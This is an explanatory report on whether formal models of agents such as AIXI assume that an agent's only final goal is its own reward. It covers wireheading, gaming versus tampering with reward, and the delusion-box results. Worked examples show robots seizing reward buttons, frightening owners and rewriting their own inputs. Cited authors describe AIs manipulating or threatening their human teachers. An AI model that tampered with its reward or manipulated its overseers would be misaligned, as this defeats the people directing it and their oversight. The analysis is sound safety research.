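# Hedonist assumptions in formal models of reward-maximizing agents

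## What does it mean to say that a formal model of an agent assumes hedonism?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that takes in information and chooses its actions to achieve a goal. Whoever writes the model has to specify that goal. In several well-known models, it is to receive as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that arrives with the agent's other inputs. The most famous of these models is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to reason about what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

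In this report, the hedonist assumption is the stipulation that an agent's final goal is its own future reward signal. Philosophers have long debated a similar claim about people, psychological hedonism, which holds that people ultimately want only their own pleasure. The assumption matters because theorists have drawn alarming predictions from models of reward-maximizing agents, for instance that a capable enough agent would take control of whatever supplies its reward. If such a prediction depends on the agent having this goal, it applies only to systems that have it.

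### Wanting only pleasure

*Hedonism* (Tilley, 2012) treats psychological hedonism as the thesis that whenever people act on purpose, their ultimate motive is a desire for their own pleasure, with the absence of pain counting as pleasure. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) defines a desire as instrumental if a person has it only because he believes that satisfying it will help to satisfy some other desire, and as ultimate otherwise. In Tilley's example, Beth wants to help Seth. The hedonist accepts that she does, but adds that with perfect insight into her own motives Beth would find that she wants to help him as a means to pleasure. The thesis is therefore compatible with kindness, and with people being wrong about why they are kind, but it rules out an ultimate desire that Seth should do well.

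Ethical hedonism is a separate claim about what has value. Jeremy Bentham held both this and the claim about motives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry points out that he asserted them almost together, saying that pain and pleasure determine both what we shall do and what we ought to do. But a person can accept either claim without the other. The reward models involve only the claim about motives, so someone can define AIXI without thinking that reward is good.

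It is also easy to mistakenly infer psychological hedonism from the much weaker claim that getting what we want pleases us. Tilley attributes this mistake to confusing the satisfaction of a desire with the satisfaction of the person who has it. A man who wants to die by electrocution and does so has his desire satisfied but feels no pleasure. Even if pleasure did follow every successful act, it would not have to be the aim. James gets a lecture from his mother each time he goes home, but he does not go home for the lecture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another weak version, on which the desire for pleasure has some influence on behavior, and notes that hardly anyone disputes it. The reward models make the stronger assumption that reward is the only thing that counts in the agent's choices.

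The Stanford entry lists apparent counterexamples to psychological hedonism as a thesis about people, such as the soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Hedonists answer that she expected a joyful afterlife, or half a second of heroic satisfaction. But being able to explain every motive this way is not evidence that the explanations are true. A hedonist can also make the thesis true by definition, by using "motivated" to mean "aimed at pleasure". The claim that an agent maximizes reward may be true by definition in a similar way.

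In a formal model, the goal is part of the definition, so no experiment could show that AIXI has a goal other than reward. Evidence becomes relevant when someone applies the model to an actual machine and claims that the machine's goal is also reward.

### A robot and a button

Suppose a household robot cleans the floor, and its owner carries a remote control with one button. At each one-minute step, the robot acts (it drives, vacuums or docks) and then receives a camera image and a number, which is 1 if the owner pressed the button during that minute and 0 if she did not. The image is an observation and the number is the reward signal. Together they form the percept, the robot's entire input at that step. The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁o₁r₁a₂o₂r₂…, and the robot's policy is the rule that determines its next action from the history.

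The same loop fits other tasks. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) illustrates it with tic-tac-toe, where the player gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The environment is everything the agent interacts with through the loop. For the robot, this includes the floor, the dirt, the owner, the button and the radio link. Even if a chip inside the robot's casing computed the reward, theorists would by convention count the chip as part of the environment, since the agent cannot simply set the reward to whatever it likes.

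A utility function scores outcomes or whole histories, and an agent with one follows the policy with the highest expected score. In economics, as Tilley explains, "utility" measures what a person prefers. The word does not refer to a feeling there, and it does not here either. Reward maximization is the special case in which the score of a history is the sum of its rewards. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI tries to maximize rₖ + … + rₘ, the total reward from the present step k to the final step m. The environment is not specified in advance, so AIXI maximizes an average of that total over the environments consistent with its history.

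Now suppose the robot gets hold of the remote and rests its arm on the button. It receives a 1 every minute while the floor stays dirty. This is called wireheading, which means obtaining reward by controlling the reward signal or its source instead of doing the intended task. The term alludes to experiments from the 1950s in which researchers placed electrodes in the pleasure centers of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) cites these experiments as a real case of wireheading.

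A robot can earn reward in unwelcome ways without wireheading. If its owner presses the button once for each full dustbag, a robot that empties the bag onto the carpet and vacuums up the dirt again is exploiting her rule, but it hasn't interfered with the signal. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming the reward function and distinguish it from tampering with the process that produces reward. That process can include a person, so a robot that frightens its owner into pressing the button is wireheading, as is one that steals the remote. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites a passage in which Hutter considers the possibility that an advanced AI that gets its reward from humans might manipulate or threaten them for more.

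### Three jobs for one number

The owner can use the button to keep score, adding up the presses at the end of the month to decide whether the robot was worth the money. Here reward is the designer's or user's measure of success, and it can be a poor one. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The owner can score an agent this way whatever its goal is. Even a robot that has no goal and follows a fixed route around the kitchen may collect many presses.

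Reward can also be what the agent plans for. A robot that does this predicts how many presses each course of action will lead to, and cleans because it expects cleaning to lead to the most. If it expected more presses from doing something else, it would do that instead. AIXI is an agent of this kind. In its case, the difference from scorekeeping is easy to miss because AIXI plans for the same quantity it can be scored on. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of universal intelligence that consists of expected cumulative reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. No agent can score higher than AIXI on that measure.

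Finally, reward can serve as data for a training algorithm. After a press, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions that came before the press more likely in similar circumstances, which is roughly what policy-gradient training does. The algorithm receives the reward, but the policy need not receive it or contain anything that represents it. Nobody can tell by reading the training code what the robot aims at after months of this, if it aims at anything.

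The hedonist assumption concerns only the quantity the agent plans to maximize. Evaluating or training an agent with reward does not require this assumption.

Garson draws nearly the same distinction for human beings. Inferential hedonism, his name for the traditional thesis, holds that people have ultimate desires only about their own pleasure and pain, and infer everything else they want from those. His reinforcement hedonism allows ultimate desires to be about anything, but holds that they last only because of their association with pleasure. On this view, a mother can want her child's good for its own sake, though the desire would fade if it never brought her any pleasure, even in imagination. Tilley makes a similar objection to inferring selfish motives from selfish genes. What a desire is about is distinct from what keeps it in existence. Likewise, a robot could have clean floors as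 its final goal because button presses shaped its policy. The parallel is imperfect because Garson is discussing creatures that definitely have desires, and a trained policy may contain nothing so definite.

The term "RL agent" (RL is short for reinforcement learning) has two senses in the field. Everitt and colleagues apply it to any agent that optimizes a cumulative reward signal, but engineers also speak of reinforcement learning whenever an algorithm trains a system on rewards. Someone who proves a theorem about agents that plan for reward still needs to show that "RL agents" in the engineers' sense plan for reward before applying the theorem to them.

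### How far reward resembles pleasure

A reward maximizer resembles a hedonist in that each has one final goal, its own reward or its own pleasure, which comes in amounts it can add and compare. Everything else matters to it only as a means to that goal. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares reward-maximizing agents with a hedonist offered this machine, since a consistent maximizer would plug in and give up everything else for the best possible feelings. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and took this to show that something matters to us besides experience. A reward maximizer has no such reason to refuse, because its designer has stipulated that only reward matters to it.

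The analogy between reward and pleasure first fails on feeling. Philosophers analyze pleasure in different ways but agree that it is a mental state, whereas the reward signal is a number, and AIXI's equations contain no term for what receiving it is like. Writers who want to include feelings in such a model have to add them. *Qualia Optimization* (2025) explicitly assumes that AI systems might have subjective experiences, and considers the quality of those experiences alongside the usual performance metrics.

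It is also not obvious that reward is the right quantity to identify with feeling good. Daswani and Leike (2015) proposed defining a reinforcement learning agent's happiness as the value of the reward and observation it has just obtained, minus the value it expected. A robot that has its reward button taped down, and correctly predicts a reward of 1 every minute from now on, gets as much reward as it can. But its happiness on this definition is zero, because nothing turns out better than it expected. The definition may be wrong, but it is coherent, and it shows that "maximizes reward" and "maximizes its own happiness" could describe quite different agents.

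Reward can also come from outside. A person's pleasure occurs in that person, while the robot's reward starts with somebody else's thumb, so another party can withhold it or bargain with it. I would not lean on this contrast too heavily

Whether a reward comes from outside the agent depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. A theorist who models an animal as a reward-maximizing agent can count the brain circuits that generate its reward as part of the environment. Pleasure can also be supplied from outside, as it is by an electrode in a rat's brain.

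### Goals about inputs and goals about the world

A goal is input-based if achieving it depends only on the inputs the agent receives, and world-based if achieving it depends on the state of the world, whatever the inputs show. Maximizing reward is an input-based goal, but input-based goals need not involve reward. For example, a robot might aim to receive camera images of a clean floor, which it could do by parking in front of a photograph of one. A robot that aims for the floor to be clean has a world-based goal. It still needs its camera to find out about the floor, but it uses the images as evidence, and parking in front of the photograph would not achieve its goal.

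World-based goals are harder to write down. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that the agent learn a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and that the utility function score the states of objects in that model. The designer then has to assume something about the world in advance, for example that it contains floors and dirt. If nothing in the learned model matches the designer's description, the agent has no working goal.

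A world-based goal can also be bad. In *reward button alignment*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes imagines programmers who connect an AI's reward function to a physical button on a wall. He expects that a brain-like AI would come to want the button pressed, much as a person who has tried an addictive drug wants more of it. He says this differs from wanting reward, just as wanting to eat when hungry does. The goal is world-based because a button press is an event in the world. But such an AI would do useful work only until it could seize the button or brainwash the people who control it, and Byrnes calls the scheme a terrible plan.

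Why would anyone confuse these goals in practice? Because for a long time they can produce the same behavior. Compare a robot whose goal is a clean floor with one whose goal is reward, and keep the button out of reach of both. Suppose the owner inspects the floor once, at the end of the day, and is a little careless: she presses the button with probability 0.9 if the floor is clean and 0.1 if it is dirty. If a policy leaves the floor clean with probability q, the probability of a press is

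0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

This goes up whenever q goes up, so the policy that is best for the floor is also best for reward, and both robots clean as well as they can.

Then the owner leaves the remote on a low table. Driving over and pressing the button gives a certain reward of 1, while perfect cleaning gives only 0.9, so the reward maximizer heads for the table. The other robot keeps cleaning, because pressing the button doesn't make the floor cleaner. The owner could not have told from her robot's behavior on earlier days which of the two she had bought.

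The calculation assumes that the owner's error rates stay the same whatever the robot does. If the robot can sweep dirt under the rug, it can raise the chance that she presses the button when the floor is dirty, and the two robots may behave differently even while she still has the remote. Planning ahead can also make them behave differently before either gets the remote. Suppose the owner keeps it in a drawer, and a robot could learn to open the drawer by giving up one day's cleaning. It would lose 0.8 in expected reward that day, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. It would then gain 0.1 on each later day with the button, so a reward maximizer that plans more than eight days past the lost one will start on the drawer now.

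## Where does AIXI stipulate that its goal is reward?

The owner could not tell from her robot's behavior whether its goal was clean floors or reward. AIXI's goal is explicit, because Hutter wrote it into the equation that defines the agent. Most of that equation does not concern reward.

### The equation, term by term

AIXI joins two older theories. Sequential decision theory describes how to act well when you know how your environment responds to you. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction describes how to predict data when you don't know what is producing them. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, puts Solomonoff's predictor in the place where decision theory needs a known environment. At step k the resulting agent takes the action

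aₖ := arg maxₐₖ Σₒₖᵣₖ … maxₐₘ Σₒₘᵣₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where m is the last step of its life and

ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) := Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

This is the version in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, with the sum over programs pulled out and labeled ξ. It is easiest to read from the right.

The program q represents an environment, reading the agent's actions and printing percepts. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. AIXI learns only by considering every program and keeping those that, given the actions it has taken, print exactly the percepts it has received. If a program prints a 0 for a minute in which the robot received a 1, AIXI discards it permanently.

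Each surviving program q gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Solomonoff's idea was to feed the machine fair coin flips in place of a program, and the weight is the chance that the flips spell out q. These weights form the universal prior, and ξ is the mixture of environments they produce. Hutter sees this weighting as a compromise between Occam's razor, which favors simple hypotheses, and Epicurus' advice to keep every hypothesis that fits.

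The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward in one possible future, and AIXI multiplies it by the weight that ξ gives to that future. To the left, max and Σ alternate. Each max stands for a choice of action, and each Σ adds up over the percepts that might come back. AIXI controls its actions but not its percepts, so it maximizes over actions and averages over percepts, in the order they occur. A chess program similarly alternates between its own best move and its opponent's best reply. The "arg" in front means the calculation returns the best action itself. AIXI takes that action, receives a real percept, and starts the calculation again for step k + 1.

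### The two places where reward comes in

Hutter stipulates the goal when he splits the agent's input into a regular part oₖ and a reward rₖ, and writes that "the goal of the agent should be to maximize received rewards." Before this step, the agent and environment are symmetric, each reading what the other writes. The agent has no goal yet, and Hutter remarks that there is not much intelligence in it.

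Splitting the percept only separates one number from the rest of the input. A robot could receive button presses and treat them as one more sensor reading, perhaps to work out when its owner is at home. The number becomes a goal when Hutter puts it in the sum that AIXI maximizes. His vocabulary makes this step easy to miss. In the introduction to his 2003 paper, he claims that most facets of intelligence come down to maximizing *some* utility function, without specifying what the function scores. A few pages later, he defines the agent's utility as the sum of its future rewards. Later versions often discount rewards, giving less weight to more distant ones, but the agent still maximizes reward.

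AIXI predicts the reward in a percept the same way it predicts the observation, so prediction requires neither the split between them nor the sum of rewards. Solomonoff's original predictor dealt with plain sequences of symbols and had no reward. Hutter reports that if some computable source μ generates a binary sequence, the predictor's expected squared errors, added up over the infinite sequence, come to at most about ½ ln 2 · K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the source. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this is roughly 350, so the errors must approach zero as the sequence continues. The same reasoning holds when Hutter adds actions, which he calls "pure spectators".

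Two variants of AIXI show that its goal can be separated from the rest of its definition. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that *minimizes* expected reward. It has the same ξ and planning horizon as AIXI and differs only in its goal. *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) replaces the environments with quantum processes and program length with a quantum measure of complexity, but its agent's percept is still an observation and a reward, and the agent still maximizes a discounted sum of rewards.

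The goal does affect which data the agent collects. As Leike and Hutter explain, AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. AIXI and its twin would start with the same beliefs but could learn quite different things.

### Working or pressing

Suppose the robot has one step left to live, so that the equation shrinks to a single max and a single sum. Suppose too that only two programs still fit its history, and that one is two bits longer than the other. The longer program then counts a quarter as much, which gives the pair weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Let the reward be any number from 0 to 1. In both environments the owner gives 0.55 for a minute's work. They differ in what happens if the robot presses the button itself: in the likelier environment a press by the robot registers at half strength, for a reward of 0.5, and in the other it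 registers at full strength, for a reward of 1. The expected rewards are

work: 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.55

press: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

so AIXI presses. It does this even though it thinks that working would probably have paid more. In the half-strength environment pressing costs it 0.05, but in the full-strength one pressing gains it 0.45, and any weight above 0.1 on the full-strength environment is enough to tip the balance.

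We now change only the score. The agent gets 1 if the cleaning gets done and 0 if it doesn't. We assume that working gets the cleaning done in both environments and that pressing gets it done in neither.

| Action | Reward if half strength (weight 0.8) | Reward if full strength (weight 0.2) | Expected reward | Expected task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Press | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

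An agent that maximizes the last column works. It has the same two programs with the same weights, and it agrees with AIXI that pressing would bring more reward on average. (Writing such a score into AIXI's equation is harder than the table suggests, because the programs print percepts and none of them comes with a part labeled "floor".)

A longer life makes pressing more attractive to AIXI, because a press also tells it which environment it is in. With two steps left, it can press once and then work if 0.5 comes back, or press again if 1 comes back. This is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.55) + 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 1.24, against 1.15 for working first and pressing afterwards, and 1.1 for never pressing. More generally, with n steps left and a weight of p on the full-strength environment, one trial press beats never pressing whenever

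0.45pn > 0.05(1 − p).

With 100 steps to go, a weight of 1 in 900 is enough. This assumes that a trial press does no lasting harm, for instance that the owner doesn't respond by locking the robot in a cupboard. Under that assumption, a reward maximizer with many steps left will try the button on little evidence, even without a separate curiosity drive. *From AGI to ASI* makes the general point that AIXI explores when it expects the information to raise its later rewards, and stops once it is sure enough of its environment.

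### Why Hutter chose reward

Someone who builds a general agent does not know beforehand what people will want from it. Reward lets people tell the agent as they go. In 2003 Hutter explained that the environment rewards the agent, and not the reverse, because humans will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter consider how to give an agent a goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have just one. People explain goals to one another in language, but this requires an agent that understands language, and even a dog understands little of what it is told. So Legg and Hutter add a separate channel that carries a single number for how good the agent's current situation is. They concede that this fixes the agent's goal in a sense,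 but they consider the goal flexible in a broader sense because they have not specified what causes the reward. Similarly, a trained animal may only want treats, but its trainer can make the treats depend on performing a trick or solving a puzzle.

This is a good argument that a reward channel can convey almost any task, but it doesn't show that the agent will do the task once it has another way to get the reward.

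Hutter recognized this difficulty in the same 2003 paper, where he described agents that manipulate or threaten their human "teachers" for reward as a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause, not one specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. This explains why an agent would be able to manipulate its teacher, but not why it would have a reason to. AIXI has a reason by definition, because the teacher controls the quantity it maximizes. An agent with another goal might also have reasons to manipulate people, but they would have to come from something other than the teacher's control of reward.

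When no manipulable humans are involved, for instance because the reward serves the agent's survival, Hutter thought that AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly. But he expected it to refrain, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term damage. In 2012 his answer was still "likely no", because a drugged agent would die and so collect little reward in the long run, though he also cited the 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that introduced the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs.

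The comparison with drugs holds only if hacking shortens the agent's life. A robot that rests its arm on the button and returns to its dock whenever its battery runs low would collect nearly the maximum reward for as long as its parts last. Hutter's argument gives AIXI a reason to avoid *reckless* wireheading, but only because recklessness would reduce its total reward. People who turn down drugs often have other reasons, such as their children or their work, and AIXI has no such reasons to leave the button alone.

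### What the optimality results measure

Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The results behind his claim all score agents by the reward they collect, so even if he is right and AIXI wants reward, they cannot support the conclusion that very intelligent agents in general will want reward.

The central result is that no agent has a higher expected total reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments using the universal prior. This follows almost directly from the definition of AIXI as the agent that maximizes that average. AIXI does not necessarily do best in each environment. Hutter gives an example with two environments. In one, a first action of 1 leads to "heaven" (a reward of 1 forever) and a first action of 0 leads to "hell" (a reward of 0 forever). In the other, the actions are swapped. Any agent that doesn't know in advance which environment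 it is in, including AIXI, will get a reward of 0 forever in one of them. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one.

The Legg-Hutter measure of universal intelligence, on which no agent outscores AIXI, is this same average. The intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) := Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

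where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. AIXI's top score is no surprise. *Universal Intelligence* says plainly that the measure descends from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's own equations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that having maximal intelligence on this measure is equivalent to an optimality property called balanced Pareto optimality, and calls this unsurprising, since the measure was defined as value in the same mixture of environments.

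A low score can mean that an agent is incompetent or that it has a different goal, and the score alone doesn't show which. AIXI's twin predicts and plans as well as AIXI but has the lowest score any policy can have. The robot whose goal was cleaning made no mistake in pursuing that goal, yet it received 0.55 where AIXI expected 0.6, so it too would score lower in that situation.

Legg and Hutter have a sensible reason for accepting this. An agent that pursues no goal gives an observer nothing to measure, and an examiner needs some way to tell very different agents what counts as success. But this makes the desire for reward a condition of taking the test. If a test rewards correct answers with sweets, a child who doesn't care for sweets may do badly, but the other children's high scores don't show that clever children like sweets. If a theorist replaced reward with some other bounded score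 in both the definition of the agent and the measure, the new agent would score highest for the same reason AIXI does now.

### How much depends on the prior

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so the universal prior depends on the choice of U. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends "slightly" on this choice. This is fair for pure prediction, because any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length, so switching machines adds only a limited number of errors.

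Leike and Hutter showed that an agent that acts on its predictions has no such protection. For any computable policy π, such as "stay in the dock and do nothing", they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from it. They build a new universal prior that gives this environment most of the weight. As long as an AIXI with this "dogmatic" prior follows π, it gets no evidence against the punishing environment, because that environment and ξ predict the same percepts. It departs from π only if the reward it expects from following π is below a threshold, which they can set as low as they like, for instance at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

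This severely weakens the claims that AIXI is optimal. With an unlucky prior, AIXI scores close to the minimum on a Legg-Hutter measure that uses a different prior. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some prior. Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI either, because every policy is Pareto optimal. Whenever another policy departs from a given one, some computable environment rewards the given policy and punishes the other from that point on. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Adding extra exploration helps, but the best-known scheme requires the agent to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

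What a reward maximizer does also depends on its prior. If the robot has a dogmatic prior on which touching the remote leads to zero reward forever, it will leave the remote alone for its whole life as long as cleaning yields reasonably high reward, even if touching the remote would in fact have yielded the maximum. Its goal is still reward, so the prediction that AIXI will seize the button requires an assumption about its beliefs as well as its goal. Leike and Hutter regard the universal Turing machines behind such priors as unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory test for a natural one. They also describe an agent with a horizon of a single step as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". By "hedonistic" they mean impatient, but in the sense relevant to this report, a reward maximizer that plans for a thousand years is equally hedonistic.

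### What researchers use AIXI for now

*From AGI to ASI*, by Hutter, Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers, places human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on a single continuum of Legg-Hutter intelligence, with AIXI as the end point. The paper states that it does not use the score literally. It uses AIXI as an upper bound for thinking about where increasingly general ability would lead. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide the plans for a modern engine, and acknowledges that AIXI is not the main driver of current AI development.

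It describes the agent as receiving, besides its observation, a reward signal that "gives partial information about the task". AIXI is uncertain which function produces its rewards, uses past rewards to narrow this down, and then maximizes the total reward it will receive. The quoted phrase could suggest that AIXI uses reward as evidence about what people want from it, as a new employee uses praise, but it does not. If the button sticks, the correct hypothesis about the robot's rewards is one on which the button is stuck, and the robot does not try to work out what the owner had in mind.

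Much recent work is on the predictive half of the theory. *From AGI to ASI* cites results suggesting that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, and treats training large models to predict internet text as a limited approximation of universal prediction. Other researchers have worked on AIXI's position outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic": AIXI exchanges actions and percepts with its environment but is not made of the same stuff. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the universe they predict and so have to predict their own actions too, but these are still reinforcement learning agents.

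*From AGI to ASI* therefore connects AIXI to today's language models mainly through the predictor ξ, which contains no goal. AIXI's recipe for a general agent would add explicit planning to this predictor. The paper leaves open how much, if at all, models come to plan when developers fine-tune them with reinforcement learning.

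## What do the delusion-box results show, and about which agents?

Because AIXI's predictor contains no goal, a theorist can replace reward with something else and keep the predictor and the planning. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau did this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They defined a general agent closely modeled on AIXI, gave it four different goals, and asked what each version would do if it could rewrite its own inputs before receiving them. The versions that seek reward, a fixed goal, and correct predictions would all rewrite their inputs, even though the last two have no reward signal.

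People suspected that AIXI would misuse its reward channel before this model existed. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Structure of AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that a reward channel "riveted to the input channel" is broken for Friendly AI, his term for AI that is reliably good for people. He added that if someone built AIXI it would commit suicide, and that if it didn't, it would kill you. He did not derive these conclusions in the message. In a LessWrong entry on the delusion box, Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013) credit him with a fuller argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and would then not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau do not cite Yudkowsky. They contributed a formal model and found that taking away the reward signal doesn't necessarily help.

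### One agent, four goals and a box

The general agent has a utility function u, which gives every history a score between 0 and 1, and a horizon function w(t, k), which sets how much the score at a future step k counts when the agent decides at step t. The agent picks the action that maximizes the expected value of

Σ w(t, k) · u(hₖ), summed over future steps k,

where hₖ is the history up to step k. It learns as AIXI does. If u is the latest reward, w is 1 for the next m steps and 0 after that, and shorter programs get more weight in the usual way, the result is AIXI again. The four versions differ only in u and w.

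| Agent | Score at a step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward it receives | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All of them, but each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction | 1 if it predicted its input correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge | Minus the total prior weight of the programs that still fit its history | Only the step m steps ahead |

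The goal agent's name is a little misleading, because its score depends on its observations alone. A designer who wants a clean kitchen has to describe the inputs that a clean kitchen would produce. (The knowledge agent's score runs from −1 to 0 and not from 0 to 1, which makes no difference to its choices.)

Ring and Orseau then split the environment into an inner environment, which contains everything the designer cares about, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The inner environment produces a percept, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. At the start the program copies its input. In the household robot, the box could be software that processes signals from the camera and radio receiver before they reach the computer that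 chooses the robot's actions. The robot can load any filter into this software. Its owner can't see the filter, because Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment has no access to the program.

The delusion box is meant to represent any real-world tampering that gives an agent a shortcut to reward, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out reward. The paper introduces it with the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles and discovers that it can do both by turning in circles. That robot games its reward function without tampering with it.

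### How sure does the reward agent have to be?

The reward agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. But it may not be certain that the box exists, and trying to use one that doesn't could waste its time. Ring and Orseau work out how confident the agent has to be to try. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward per step that it expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it.

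If the agent uses the box, it expects at least p × 1, since it gets 1 per step if the box exists and cannot get less than 0 if it doesn't. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most

p × r + (1 − p) × 1,

because even in a world without a box it cannot earn more than 1 per step. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

p > pr + 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(2 − r).

For an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. For one that expects 0.9, it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A robot whose owner already gives it a reward of 1 every minute never crosses the threshold, because the box can't increase its reward.

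These numbers overstate how cautious the agent needs to be. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing, and that honest work in a world without a box earns 1. Suppose instead that honest work earns 0.9 with or without a box, and that a failed attempt still earns 0.8 because the robot loses only a little cleaning time. The expected reward from using the box is then p + 0.8(1 − p), which exceeds 0.9 when p is above 0.5. If a failed attempt still earns the full 0.9, any p above zero is enough. That could easily happen in this model, since the robot can send a program to the box and vacuum the hall in the same action. The calculation also leaves out the option of trying the box once and going back to work if nothing happens. Like a trial press of the reward button, this option is worth more the longer the agent has left.

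Giving the robot higher rewards therefore protects its owner only partly. Higher rewards make the box less attractive while the robot is unsure that the box exists, but once the robot is sure, any reward below the maximum of 1 is worse than the box.

The reward agent has to overwrite only one number, its reward, so it can let the camera image through and keep learning about the house. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box with human drug use, but note that the agent, unlike the human, can still reason and receive information. It therefore avoids the long-term damage that Hutter expected to deter AIXI. Despite the name "delusion box", the agent need not have false beliefs. Its history includes the program it sent to the box, so it can predict that its owner would find the floor dirty.

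Ring and Orseau add that the delusion box would also be used by a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility. The proof requirement prevents mistakes about what serves the utility function, but it would not stop the machine from using the box, because doing so raises its utility as its designer defined it.

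### The agents without a reward signal

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the original rat experiments when the agent is a reward agent, because in both cases an action raises the reward directly. He says no such precise analogy is possible for agents without a reward signal. These agents have no reward to obtain, so they can't wirehead in the strict sense, but they can still rewrite their inputs.

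Suppose the robot's goal is to receive five camera images in a row of a clean kitchen floor. Honestly, this takes ten minutes of cleaning followed by five minutes of pictures, or 15 steps. With the box it takes five steps, because the robot can start the pictures at once. The goal agent halves the value of success for each step it has to wait, so success is worth 2⁻⁵ with the box and 2⁻¹⁵ without it. Using the box has an expected value of at least p × 2⁻⁵, and the robot will use it, at the latest, once

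p × 2⁻⁵ > 2⁻¹⁵, which is the same as p > 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

In general, the threshold is 2 to the power of the observation length minus the action length. A goal agent will try the box if it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that one exists, whereas the guarantee for the reward agent required a probability of 67 or 91 percent.

The tiny threshold comes almost entirely from the horizon function, so it doesn't show that goal agents are far more prone to delusion than reward agents. An agent that values success in one minute twice as much as success in two is so impatient that it will gamble on almost any shortcut. If each step of delay reduced the value by one percent, the same robot would have a threshold of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. This more patient agent would still use the box when it was sure enough that the box would work, provided that the box gave it the right observations sooner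 than honest work would.

The prediction agent uses the box because it scores a point for each input it predicts correctly, and the real world is hard to predict. Ring and Orseau rely on a standard result about learning by elimination. Each wrong prediction discards at least half of the remaining weight of programs, so a predictor in an environment of prior weight ρ makes roughly −log ρ errors before identifying it. Suppose that environments with a box have a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰, while the true environment, with its particular furniture and owner, has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent then needs only about 10 errors to become confident that there is a box, but about 1,000 to learn the details of the house. Once more than half of the remaining weight is on environments with a box, the agent programs the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, and can then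 predict every input correctly.

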